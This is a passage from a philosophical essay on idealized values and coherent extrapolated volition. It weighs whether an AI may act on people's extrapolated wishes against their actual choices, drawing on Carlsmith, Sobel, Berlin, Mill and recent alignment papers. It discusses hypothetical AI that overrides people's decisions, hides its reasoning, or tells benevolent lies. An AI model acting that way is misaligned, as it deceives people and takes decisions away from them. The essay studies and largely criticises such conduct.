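Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, and he can see for himself what is good about that. Galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, and by hypothesis, Joe would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. Carlsmith asks whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious that Joe can't see, or has become an alien who happens to have started out as Joe.

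If Joe's values were written down somewhere, he could check whether his idealized self still held them. Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers typed "maximize paperclips" into a slot made for its goals. They could make Clippy vastly more intelligent, then look in the slot to confirm that it still wanted paperclips. Human beings have no such slot. Their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, and theorists turn to idealization because they hope it will produce definite values from the tangle. They can't also require it to leave a person's values unchanged, because there was no definite set to begin with.

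This makes galaxy Joe harder to criticize as well as harder to defend, because a critic who says that galaxy Joe's values are not Joe's needs some fact about what Joe's values are, and on many questions there may be no such fact. But some of Joe's values are still clear. He cares about the puppies because they would be happy, and galaxy Joe's machines apparently feel nothing. If galaxy Joe has stopped caring whether anyone is there to enjoy the world he wants, he has dropped one of the few commitments that Joe could name with confidence. Galaxy Joe may have a good reason, but Joe has no way to tell.

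Carlsmith then applies the procedure to nonhumans. An engineer could expand a dog or an ant, step by step, into a being with full information. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding whether to put down their dog Fido should consult the nearest "galaxy-brained former-Fido", and what a rock would value if it knew everything. It seems strange to let any of these beings decide what the original dog, ant or rock values, and Carlsmith wonders what makes humans different. He calls this a hazy sense of unease, not a precise objection.

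People sometimes want their idealized selves to be consulted. A woman may wonder what she would think if she were less angry or had read more history, and may intend to follow the answer. As far as anyone knows, Fido never wonders what a wiser Fido would say, and a rock has no wishes. If this is what makes humans different, galaxy Joe's authority depends on Joe's wish to be guided by him, not on galaxy Joe's brilliance. Joe, wanting to understand the world better, may wish to be guided by a version of himself who has had another fifty years to think, but not by a being he finds incomprehensible.

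### Better off dead

An idealized self might also look down on the person it came from. crazy88 and Muehlhauser describe Sobel's 1994 objection that an idealized self might become so used to its own abilities that it thinks its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. They compare this with how people today might regard their own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. They might judge such a life by how much they had lost and overlook how good it still was. Sobel allows that death is sometimes good for someone, but he worries that the idealized self would recommend it out of bias. If CEV has the same fault, the extrapolated volition of a perfectly contented person might favour killing them.

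Yudkowsky suspects that the objection relies on a known quirk of human judgement. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. An idealized self that kept this habit would see ordinary life as an enormous loss. But the habit makes people's preferences inconsistent, so an AI would have to remove it anyway to get coherent wishes. He would then give the idealized self an accurate model of the actual person, so that it knew how much joy each improvement would bring that person.

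This is a good answer to the charge of bias. An idealized self with steady standards would not despise a life merely for being worse than its own. The answer helps less if the idealized self's standards have changed. A being who had come to value only mathematical discovery could know exactly how happy the labourer was and still see no point in his happiness.

Another commenter in the same discussion replies that Sobel has misjudged what the advisor would want. If the advisor's existence is so much better, the obvious advice is to raise the ordinary person to the same level. The commenter adds that this should always be possible, because the extrapolator must have already done it once to produce the advisor. That doesn't follow if the AI uses an abstract model, as Yudkowsky intends, because predicting what an enhanced person would want is much easier than safely enhancing a living one.

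The reply also assumes the point in dispute, that the idealized self is the same person. If it is, raising someone to its level is a kind of growth and obviously better than death. But if the idealized self is somebody else, raising someone to its level means removing them and putting the advisor in their place, so the advice would differ from Sobel's version mainly in providing a successor. The reply can therefore reassure people who already reject the charge of replacement, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to reject it.

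It also doesn't change the advisor's low opinion of the actual life. Imagine a professor who tells a fisherman that his life would be worth living if he became a professor. The offer may be generous, but the professor still sees no value in a fisherman's life. If the fisherman declines, the professor has no advice left except Sobel's.

### Whether it is the same person

"A different person" has at least two meanings. *What makes me the person I am* distinguishes numerical identity from qualitative identity. Numerical identity concerns whether someone at one time is the same individual as someone at another. Qualitative identity consists of the properties a person must mention to fully answer "Who am I?" A soldier who comes home a different man has changed in the qualitative sense, but he still owes the money he borrowed before he left. An idealized self could likewise be numerically the same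 person while lacking nearly all the properties the person would mention in that answer.

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols reported five experiments in which participants judged how much various mental changes would affect who someone is. Participants gave the most weight to moral traits. Memories also mattered, especially emotional and autobiographical ones, while perception mattered very little. These results suggest that people may not see an idealized self as the same person if its moral outlook has changed, even if it remembers everything.

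But the direction of the change also matters. In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia used the story of a nineteenth-century railway worker whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his head. In one version a kind man becomes cruel, and in the other a cruel man becomes kind. Participants were more inclined to say the original man was gone if he had become cruel, although the two changes were equally large.

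George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014) that participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour that the participants themselves considered morally good. People who disagreed about morality could therefore disagree about who somebody really was.

Most people would apparently count an improved Fred as Fred, but if they do so because they approve of the improvement, a defender of CEV can't use their answer as independent evidence that the idealized self is the same person. Someone who doubted that Fred had improved would be more likely to say that he was gone. The participants also judged human-sized changes in other people, so their answers tell us little about what they would say of galaxy Joe. The experiments do suggest why people find the charge of replacement more persuasive when the idealized self has frightening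 values than when it has admirable ones.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that numerical identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons putting each half of a man's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be him. Yet Parfit thought the man would be wrong to regard this as being as bad as death, because each of them would have the psychological links to him that matter in ordinary survival.

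Carlsmith offers idealizers a similar reply. He allows that galaxy Joe may not be Joe, but suggests that some form of psychological continuity could be enough for galaxy Joe's attitudes to determine what is valuable relative to Joe. This answers the identity objection, since the two no longer need to be the same person.

It is a much weaker reply to the values charge. Parfit distinguished connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an event or still having the same intention, from continuity, which can run through a long chain of overlapping links. Connectedness comes in degrees and fades with time. An old man may have few direct links to the boy he was, even though the chain between them never broke. Galaxy Joe could likewise be fully continuous with Joe but barely connected to him. If direct links are what people care about, Joe has little reason to treat galaxy Joe's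 wishes as his own.

Children change greatly, by small steps, as they grow up. A six-year-old can't understand why anyone would want a mortgage or fall in love, and may find kissing disgusting, but hardly anyone concludes that the adult has replaced the child. Parents also give some weight to what the adult will want, as when they insist on dental treatment that the child hates. So an idealized self's wishes can be incomprehensible to the present person without belonging to somebody else.

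This comparison answers the identity charge and part of the values charge. It shows that people can accept even a great change in values as development. However, the child will live the adult's life, and will have the bad teeth if she never sees a dentist. An idealized self may never exist outside a calculation, so it may have no future of its own to protect. The comparison doesn't answer the authority charge. A woman of forty has no right to give orders to the child she used to be, and parents' right to make a child see the dentist comes from their own responsibility for the child.

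Carlsmith's trust in his imagined selves also fades gradually. He sometimes pictures himself as a ghost with unlimited time and patience, who can travel anywhere and watch how different choices turn out. He trusts the ghost more because it can't understand anything that his own brain couldn't. If he lets it copy itself, alter its mind and found a civilization, he still hopes it will do well. But his confidence in its values weakens as it becomes harder to recognize, and he can't name a moment when it stops speaking for him.

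### An advisor need not be the person advised

Defenders can drop the claim that the idealized self is the same person. People take advice from others, such as doctors and old friends, and Railton's idealized self was an advisor from the start. Even Rosati, as quoted by Shemmer, says that the idealized self need not be the same person in the "ordinary sense", and that it is enough if the fully informed standpoint "speaks to those concerns that led us to seek" it.

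That concession answers the identity charge, at least as a complete objection, but the defender must now show that the advisor still responds to the person's concerns. Rosati doubts that anyone can guarantee this, because becoming fully informed would change a personality in so many ways that it might introduce traits the actual person would rightly find repugnant.

Shemmer finds a related gap in Railton's appeal to what the idealized self would want the actual self to want. Wanting something for a person is not always wanting what is good for them. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often because he likes a clean path. If an idealized self wanted leisure for itself and hard labour for its ordinary counterpart, that would not show that hard labour was good for the counterpart, since the idealized self might just be cruel.

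The obvious fix is to require the advisor to be benevolent. Shemmer objects that this would make the definition circular, because benevolence means wanting to promote somebody's good, which is what the theory was meant to define. The objection applies to Railton's definition and to any similar theory. It is less of a problem for a practical method like CEV, whose designers can use an ordinary understanding of benevolence without defining it. They would still have to make the advisor benevolent, because being well informed would not be enough to make it so.

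Noggle proposes that the self can supply the missing connection. He distinguishes the central concerns that make someone who they are from peripheral ones, and thinks that a theory of a person's good based on the central concerns can resist the slide toward a godlike observer. Dave's wish for company could be central. If it is, an advisor who recommended a cat would be serving it, and an advisor who recommended that Dave learn to stop needing company would be harder to defend. This is the most promising answer to the values charge, because it identifies what has to survive the changes. It is less useful for people who don't know what their central concerns are, and least useful for the many who are torn between two of them.

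None of this gives the advisor a right to decide. Shemmer considers a man whose idealized self has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The converted self thinks the man should convert too, but the man, who knows of this advice, reasonably sees no reason to. Shemmer proposes that an advisor should give only advice that the person could in principle reasonably accept. The person need not understand the justification, but someone they have good reason to trust must be able to. Otherwise, he says, the advice becomes "an imposition".

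Lonnie's clear liquids easily meet that standard, because any competent doctor could explain the reason for them. The conversion fails unless someone the man trusts could see a reason for it that doesn't depend on having already converted. Galaxy Joe's machines also fail, unless someone is clever enough to follow galaxy Joe's reasons and still close enough to Joe for him to trust them.

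## The case for leaving the judgement with actual people

Someone can accept that people often misjudge their own good, and that wiser versions of them would judge it better, but still deny that those versions have the right to decide for them. This objection, the authority charge, rests on the fact that nobody has actually made the choice the idealized self would make.

### Berlin's warning

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin distinguished two senses of freedom. Negative freedom is the range of things a person can do without interference from others, and positive freedom is being one's own master. Berlin thought both were worth having, but he believed rulers had often used the idea of self-mastery to justify oppression.

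The trouble starts when someone divides the self into a part that should rule and a part that should obey. A man who can't stop drinking may say that the real him wants to be sober, and he may be right. But some philosophers and politicians went on to identify everyone's real self with reason, or with a nation or church, and to dismiss people's everyday wishes as those of a lower self. Anyone who claims to know what a man's real self wants can then override everything he says and still claim to be carrying out his will. Isaiah Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation", because it treats what a man would choose if he were something he is not as what he actually chooses.

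Berlin accepted that forcing people to do something for their own good sometimes benefits them. He objected to the further claim that, because their real selves agree, nobody has forced them. An official who admits to overruling someone has to explain what the danger is and why a warning wouldn't be enough, but one who believes the person secretly consents has nothing to explain and can treat any protest as further proof of confusion.

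Yudkowsky comes close to making the same claim. He counts it as an advantage of CEV that humanity never hands its destiny to "an external god", since the AI follows humanity's own volition. That is reasonable in the case of Fred and the diamond. But suppose the AI does something because people's extrapolated selves would want it, even though nearly everyone alive rejects it. Calling that self-government would be the impersonation Berlin described. Yudkowsky is more careful when he denies that CEV has moral authority, but then the AI needs some other justification for overruling people.

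Berlin also doubted that greater knowledge would lead people to agree. At the start of the lecture, he observed that where people agree about ends, only technical questions about means are left. He expected disagreement about ends to last, because real goods such as liberty and equality compete with one another. An AI could tell two citizens exactly what a new tax would do to poverty and personal freedom, and they might still disagree about whether to adopt it, without either being mistaken.

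But everyone must sometimes appeal to what people would choose. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, though, Mill thought the bystander should warn the man and then let him cross, since only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

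Governments go further than Mill by making adults wear seat belts and save for retirement, including adults who know the statistics and object. Supporters can defend these laws by pointing to the misery they prevent, without claiming that the objectors secretly agree. Yudkowsky could defend an AI in the same way, but he would have to give up one of CEV's main attractions, the promise to give people what they themselves want rather than somebody else's idea of what is good for them.

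### Fred's right to refuse

Yudkowsky's rule for human helpers resembles Mill's. Once Fred has heard the argument, his refusal settles the matter. Yudkowsky notes that society makes exceptions, such as for parents and children, and he calls these exceptions dangerous. He then exempts AI from the rule, arguing that humans and genies need different precautions.

The exemption makes sense if Yudkowsky's two reasons for the rule, bad guesses and a taste for interfering, are the only ones, since a better helper might have neither fault. But suppose Fred's sister has correctly predicted his regrets for forty years and has nothing to gain from running his life. She advises him not to marry Clara. He listens, disagrees and sets a date. Neither reason applies to her, yet most people would say she has no right to stop the wedding, because it is Fred's marriage.

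A defender of CEV might reply that people say this only because they have never met anyone so reliable. But a guest at the wedding could be certain that Fred will regret it and still think the decision is his.

Yudkowsky himself gives a further reason in discussing people who disagree with CEV. He says that he needs to make his own decisions so that he can someday grow up and vote. He also thinks that people should invent their own philosophies. If they kept asking their extrapolated volitions for answers, they might one day find that they had no other method left. This reason applies even if the AI is never wrong, because a more reliable AI makes it more tempting to stop thinking.

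His remedy is a CEV that will "shut up and help", because he guesses that an AI would harm people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning. This might prevent dependence, but it also denies Fred the chance to hear the argument and turn it down, which the rule for human helpers gave him.

Silence also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. When a minister overrules people, they can find out who did it and demand reasons. Yudkowsky admits that, until people vote directly, it will be hard to trace who is responsible for particular choices made under CEV, because no human may have intended them.

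Yudkowsky hopes that CEV would interfere very little with daily life. He imagines it choosing a few background rules, simple enough for people to learn and predict, and letting individuals run their own lives within them. Fred could marry whomever he liked. But the rules would determine the kind of world he married in, and he would have no more say over them than he now has over ageing, which is Yudkowsky's example of a background rule.

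### Choosing which advisors to heed

Carlsmith responds to his own doubts about galaxy Joe by treating idealized selves as advisors. A person can consult a calmer self, a better-informed self or a civilization of imagined copies, and each has only as much authority as the person chooses to give it.

Carlsmith reaches this view partly through a puzzle. Suppose Joe should do whatever he would do with full information, and he now has it. Then he should do whatever he would do in his current situation. But in that situation he would try to do what he should, so the rule is circular. He can settle the question only by making up his mind, since there is no better-informed version of him to defer to. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and that they have to do some of this choosing long before they know everything.

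The puzzle doesn't affect every theory of idealized values. Carlsmith notes that desires, unlike decisions, can arise in someone without being chosen. Railton can therefore avoid the circle, because he asks what an informed self would want. It's also unclear why the actual Joe's choice should count for more than that of a Joe who knows everything. The best answer is that some choices, like promises, commit only the person who makes them, so even a wiser brother couldn't take a vow on Joe's behalf.

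A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend can reject this idealized self, along with whatever in him would have produced it. He treats the prediction as one more fact that the friend must decide how to respond to. An ideal advisor theorist who had accepted the procedure that led to Voldemort would instead have to define the friend's good as whatever Voldemort wanted for him.

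Carlsmith thinks people can still be wrong about how to get what they already value, and can learn from agreement among their possible selves. For example, if none of the people Joe might plausibly become would want him to spend his life eating bricks, Joe has good reason not to. But Carlsmith admits that he has not fully worked out how a choice can be more than arbitrary when there is no standard for judging it correct.

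How much someone should defer to a process of reflection may also depend on how settled their convictions are. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that someone who is very unsure what matters has a lot to gain from deferring, but someone with firm convictions might give up something worth fighting for in exchange for a fairly arbitrary result.

### Acting for someone else

Carlsmith writes about people deciding for themselves. But a guardian or doctor often has to decide for somebody else, and can't create that person's values for them.

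English law offers some guidance. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because they make an unwise decision. Before concluding that a person can't decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them do so. If the person still can't, someone else may act in the person's best interests, but must consider the person's past and present wishes and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person's decision if they could make one.

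The Act therefore uses a hypothetical person only when the actual one can't judge, and the hypothetical person keeps the actual person's values. This makes it much closer to Mill's bridge example than to galaxy Joe. If an unconscious Jehovah's Witness needs a blood transfusion, her doctors should consider whether she would refuse it, not whether she would have left her religion after fifty years of study.

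The method doesn't work for anyone who has never had settled values. Yudkowsky worries that if an AI extrapolated a baby purely from the baby's own mind, it might produce a "super-infant" instead of an adult, because the idea that babies should grow into adults comes from genes and parents. He would let the extrapolated majority decide what babies should become. Parents who want to leave judgement with actual people can't leave it with a baby either, so they also have to rely on their own ideas of a good life. But they can teach the child to question those ideas, and they can hand over decisions as the child becomes able to make them.

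### Governing without an agreed endpoint

Several recent proposals in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act on suitable goals, try to avoid relying on a hypothetical humanity whose members agree. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, lack of time to think or impulses that people's best selves would disown. They see coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the purest expression of that idea. They argue that societies work even though their members disagree about fundamental values, because norms, courts and legislatures settle conflicts that argument cannot resolve.

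Leibo and colleagues draw on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought that people learn the morality of their own culture as a whole, rather than starting with a small shared core and adding local customs to it. People may feel a breach of their culture's most local rules as strongly as a breach of rules that every culture shares. An AI built on the shared rules alone would leave out much of what people care about, so Leibo and colleagues prefer many AI systems that different communities can adapt. They also want designers to pay attention to whoever loses each decision about a shared system, because a society can't flourish if the losers give up on it.

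Leibo and colleagues' criticism is partly unfair to Yudkowsky. In his story, religious terrorists who are building an AI ask what advice they would give an atheist in the same position. Leibo and colleagues take the story to show the two sides discovering that they share an extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's essay, the two sides agree only on a procedure, and the terrorists accept it because they expect everyone to see the truth of Islam in the end. Yudkowsky also allows that extrapolation may find no agreement at all.

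The criticism is stronger when applied to cases where agreement fails. CEV leaves options open where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, but a court can't tell two parents who both want custody of a child that it will wait for their wishes to converge. Much of politics consists of decisions like this, and institutions can make them in ways the losing side will put up with. However, people may also put up with a terrible arrangement. Leibo and colleagues concede that slaveholding societies considered slavery appropriate, and that what is appropriate in a society isn't always good.

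*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI more room to improve on what people ask for. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that users may prefer flattery to truth, or quick answers to understanding, and they want AI systems to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They describe CEV as a forerunner of their approach, but they expect many people and institutions to keep pursuing different goals, and don't assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

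Laukkonen and colleagues' main safeguard is a distinction between "consented guidance" and "technocratic imposition". If a woman asks an AI to help her stop checking her phone at night, it may remind her of that goal when she reaches for the phone at midnight. If the developer decides she ought to sleep more and builds in the reminder without asking her, it is imposing a goal on her. They compare good guidance with the work of a lawyer or doctor, who knows more than the client but lets the client decide. They would also let people choose a system that just follows instructions.

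That distinction is harder to apply to the way developers build these systems. Laukkonen and colleagues propose selecting training data that encourages virtue and testing models against measures of flourishing, and developers would do much of this before any user could consent. The paper's answer is to spread control among many communities and institutions, so that no single group's idea of a good life dominates. This gives users more choice, but they would still be choosing among characters that other people designed.

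### Limits on what an AI may do

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, keep the idea that AI should serve people's aspirations, but rule out some conduct regardless of anyone's wishes, actual or extrapolated. They want an AI to pursue competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. It may not break any of these limits to achieve a better outcome, and should refuse if it can't help without breaking one.

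Kazeev and Phan disagree with CEV most clearly about benevolent lies. Patients who are overconfident about a treatment may follow it more faithfully, and the owner of a doomed business may give it up sooner if an advisor hides some of the facts. An AI that cared only about outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. An AI running CEV would do the same if it concluded that idealized humanity approved. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the deception in either case. The AI could choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does, but it couldn't make things up.

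This kind of honesty protects people's ability to judge, since Fred can't meaningfully reject an argument if the AI has lied to him about the facts. It also leaves him free to make a foolish decision. Yudkowsky refused to write a list of rights into CEV because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong, and Kazeev and Phan could be wrong about their limits too. But a mistaken limit on an AI's conduct mostly means people get less help from it, and they can still decide for themselves.

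Kazeev and Phan don't fully trust actual people either. They argue that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that an AI that copied local opinion would reinforce that discrimination. They cite a 2014 UNICEF estimate that roughly 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. About 30% of adults believe that physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly.

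Their limits would probably do little for these children, because the limits restrict how an AI treats the person using it much more than how that person treats anyone else. Hitting a child at home is still lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, by the paper's own count. An accurate and honest AI would have to tell parents that the practice is harmful, but a father who accepted the harm for the sake of obedience could keep hitting his child.

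### People who have no say

Leaving judgement with actual people is most troubling when their decisions harm others. Fred bears many of the consequences himself when he marries against his sister's advice, but when a father decides to beat his son, the son suffers. That the father has heard the argument and still disagrees doesn't settle the matter, because the decision doesn't affect only his own life. Animals and people not yet born are in a weaker position than the son, since they can't protest at all.

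Supporters of the position can answer that a person's right to run his own life does not include a right to run other people's. They can overrule the father openly, on the grounds that the boy has a right not to be beaten, without claiming that a wiser version of the father would want to stop. Berlin's warning supports this approach, which makes those who intervene defend what they are doing.

That works when enough people with power already recognize the harm. In a society where nearly everyone beats their children, those who would have to intervene are beating their own. Enslaved people spoke out and resisted, but slaveholding societies refused for centuries to listen. A society could be equally wrong about animals, which can't speak out or organize resistance.

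CEV doesn't count these victims' wishes either, because it extrapolates the wishes of existing human beings. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated majority decide whether to include chimpanzees. He worries about a case in which only 20% of humanity cares about niceness. The other 80% might agree to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule wouldn't harm those voters. Extrapolation may make the voters wiser and kinder, but the victims would still depend on the voters' sympathy.

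If extrapolated people really would be kinder, however, refusing to act on their wishes has a downside. An AI might correctly predict that after a few years of honest reflection, almost everyone alive would be horrified by how they treat animals. Carlsmith's approach would let people hear this prediction as advice. But the people deciding whether to take the advice would benefit from ignoring it, and the animals would keep suffering while people decided.

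## Whether the order of learning and reflection changes the result

An AI that reports what people would think after years of honest reflection assumes that their reflection could end in only one way. If their conclusions depend on which books they read first or whom they happen to meet, the AI has several equally accurate reports to choose from.

A chance meeting can change what a person comes to value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines a man meeting Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He might move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. Nobody would say that someone else had replaced him. But if he had never met her, he might have developed quite different politics, and that version of him would have just as good a claim to show what his original values really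 were. Carlsmith suspects that idealized selves could differ in the same way, even if each eventually learned everything.

### When two changes commute

Let v stand for everything about a person that affects what they value and how they will respond to the next thing they learn. Let E(v) be the same person after some experience, and A(v) the same person after hearing some argument. The two changes commute if A(E(v)) and E(A(v)) contain the same values. For example, putting on a hat and socks commute, but putting on socks and shoes don't. An extrapolation is path-dependent if making the same changes in a different order leads to different final values.

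If any two changes give the same result in either order, whatever state the person is in, then any number of changes will give the same result in any order, because repeatedly swapping adjacent changes can turn one order into any other. Without that guarantee, there may be many orders to check, since even ten changes can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

In a toy case with invented numbers, a man gives strangers' interests a weight of 0.4 relative to his own family's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A year's work in a refugee camp would add 0.2 to that weight. A certain argument for impartiality would convince him if his weight were at least 0.5, and he would then move halfway to 1. If his weight were lower, he would find the argument absurd and move halfway to 0.

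| Order | At the start | After the first change | After the second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp, then argument | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Argument, then camp | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The two resulting men have had the same experience and heard the same argument. Neither knows a relevant fact that the other doesn't, yet one gives strangers twice as much weight as the other does.

Thinking for longer could make the difference bigger. If both men keep going over the argument, the first moves to 0.9, then 0.95, and on towards 1, while the second falls to 0.2, then 0.1, and on towards 0. But a different argument could bring them together. Suppose it moved anyone who heard it halfway from their current view to 0.7. The man who went to the camp first would end up at 0.65, and the man who heard the argument first would end up at 0.75. The order would still matter at this point, but each further hearing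 would halve the gap, and after ten more the two men would be about 0.0001 apart. A defender of extrapolation can therefore accept that order matters along the way, as long as further reflection removes the difference.

The man in these examples eventually goes through every change on the list, but real people don't, and what they learn early affects what they learn later. A model called the Pólya urn shows how much this can matter. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls settles towards a long-run value, which at the start is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If eight of the first ten draws are red, there is about a 97% chance that red will have the majority in the long run. If eight of the first ten tosses of a fair coin are heads, the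 long-run share of heads is still half.

Adding a red ball and a blue ball to the urn gives the same contents in either order. Early draws matter because they change the odds of later ones, much as a reader who enjoys Seneca is more likely to pick up Marcus Aurelius. Full information would remove this kind of dependence, because the reader would have to read everybody. It wouldn't settle the disagreement between the two men in the toy case, who still disagree after hearing everything.

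Anyone who watches a single urn will see the share of red become steadier, and may conclude that it was always going to end up there. They would have to start again with a new urn to find out that it could have ended up somewhere else. An idealized self's convictions could be misleading in the same way, because they could be settled and still depend on the order of learning and reflection.

This strengthens the charge that the resulting values are not the person's own. The man with a weight of 0.4 contributed his starting values and his ways of responding, but he may have had no view about whether the camp should come before the argument. In that case, whoever picks the order would help decide what "he" turns out to value. If he does have a view, perhaps because he distrusts moral theories formed before seeing much of life, the order also comes from him. Yudkowsky's clause "extrapolated as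 we wish that extrapolated" allows for such preferences. But Carlsmith imagines a man, Bob, whose preferred way of working out his values depends on the weather, what he had for breakfast and the order in which he has read certain books. Someone could ask Bob which of these preferences best represents his real plan, but his answer might depend on the same kinds of things.

### Sobel's discordant chorus

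Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that a person's fully informed preferences can't determine what is good for them. Two of his objections concern time and order.

He calls the first the problem of too many voices. People's outlooks change as they age, so each moment at which the idealization could begin gives a different idealized self. Suppose Nora wants to write novels at 20 and to run her family's farm at 50. The Nora idealized from age 20 may recommend a different life from the Nora idealized from age 50, even though both have all the facts.

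As crazy88 and Muehlhauser explain, the three obvious responses each need further defence. A theorist could pick one moment as the correct one, but it would be hard to say why Nora at 34 should overrule Nora at 35. They could combine the advice of all the Noras, but would then need a way to decide how much of one Nora's satisfaction makes up for another's disappointment. Economists and philosophers have long struggled to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and the same difficulty arises between one person's preferences at different ages. Finally, the theorist could say that the idealized Noras would all agree. That might be true, but it is a substantial claim about human psychology that doesn't follow from their having the same information.

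The other objection is about how an idealized self could learn what different lives are like. Sobel argues that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. A villager may be content partly because he has never thought of leaving his valley. Someone who has lived in a large city can't learn what that contentment is like just by moving to the village, because he would know what he was missing. If he lived in the village first, his experience of the city would be different too.

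Sobel thinks the most plausible solution is amnesia. The idealized self lives one life, forgets it completely, and then lives the next, until it has lived them all. Then all its memories return and it compares the lives. Because it lives each life with no memory of the earlier ones, the order shouldn't matter.

Sobel thinks this fails for two reasons, one of which is that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it. When the memories return, the idealized self sees the village with the outlook of someone who has lived thousands of other lives. It can remember that the villager was content, but may no longer be able to appreciate why, and so may judge his life badly.

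The process might also drive the idealized self insane. A theorist could stipulate that it stays sane, but crazy88 and Muehlhauser point out that this may rule out every suitable candidate. Anyone who could stand having all those memories at once might be too different from Nora to speak for her.

Amnesia also removes only some of the effects of order. It keeps the lives separate while the idealized self is living them, but the idealized self still has to compare them afterwards. It may reach a different verdict if it compares the village with a monastery before comparing it with the city. It could repeat the comparisons in every order, but it would still need a rule for cases where the verdicts differed.

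### A parliament of selves

The parliament that crazy88 and Muehlhauser propose does not require amnesia. Nora's parliament would seat simulated versions of her that started at different ages and developed along different paths. Each member would live only one life, so none would have to recover from living thousands. Disagreement between the Noras would also no longer be a problem, because they would settle it by voting and bargaining. crazy88 and Muehlhauser say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew what their own parliaments had decided.

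In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky says he likes the idea because it seems to give programmers a definite procedure for turning several possible volitions, even those of a single person, into one coherent answer. He doesn't find it very plausible as an ultimate theory of what is valuable.

How definite the procedure is depends on who sits in the parliament. crazy88 and Muehlhauser warn that if most of Nora's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". Excluding insane members seems easy to justify. It is harder to decide whether to exclude a Nora who joined a strict religious order at 25 and now regards all the other Noras as lost. Excluding her would mean judging her path before the vote meant to settle such matters, but including her would give a seat to someone whose values the present Nora might find bizarre.

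The parliament also needs a rule for allocating seats. In the toy case, suppose the man was 70% likely to hear the argument before he had a chance to work in the camp. If members get seats in proportion to how likely their paths were, the selves who give strangers a weight of 0.4 hold 70% of the seats. If each order gets one seat, the vote is tied. If seats depend on how long the man would hold each view, a self who changed his mind quickly gets very little say, even if he had an excellent reason for changing it. Each rule has some merit, and the man's present values may not favour any of them.

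Carlsmith doubts that people could identify a best set of rules for such a parliament without relying on values they already hold. But he thinks they can rule some sets out. Members who disagree about which voting system to use may still all reject one that would make every member lose horribly.

The parliament may settle on a view that none of its members holds. Suppose the members at 0.8 and 0.4 agree on 0.6. The person would not reach 0.6 by reflecting, whichever order he learned things in, and if he did hold that view, he would move to 0.8 the next time he heard the argument.

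This isn't always a reason to reject it. Nora may feel torn between writing and farming, and a life in which she farms in summer and writes in winter could suit her better than the life either idealized self would choose. The compromise would then represent the actual Nora, who has both wishes. But if some of her idealized selves want children and others don't, no compromise on that question would satisfy both sides. They could trade, so that one side decides about children and the other about where she lives. Whether the trade was good for Nora would depend on how much each issue mattered to her, and her idealized selves might have come to care about things she doesn't.

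crazy88 and Muehlhauser raise one more practical worry. If the simulations have to be fairly accurate, the members might be beings with moral claims of their own. Path dependence makes this more serious, because an AI that had to explore many orders of development would have to create many more of them, unless it could predict their views without simulating them in such detail.

### Order effects among philosophers

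None of this would matter much if order had little effect on people's moral views. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested for such an effect in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*. Their online experiment compared 324 professional philosophers with 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 non-academics. Participants judged pairs of imaginary cases presented in different orders. In a well-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, someone can save them by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, by pushing one person in front of it. People who read about the pushing first tend to judge the switching more harshly.

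The philosophers' judgements depended on order about as much as everybody else's. This alone doesn't show that order changes the final result, because someone who has read only one case has less information than someone who has read both. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked the philosophers about general moral principles after they had all read the same cases. One was the doctrine of double effect, which says roughly that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a foreseen side effect. The order of the cases influenced which principles the philosophers endorsed.

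In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested nearly 500 philosophers and more than 900 other academics. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the scenario and different ways of describing it. The delay didn't reduce the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it.

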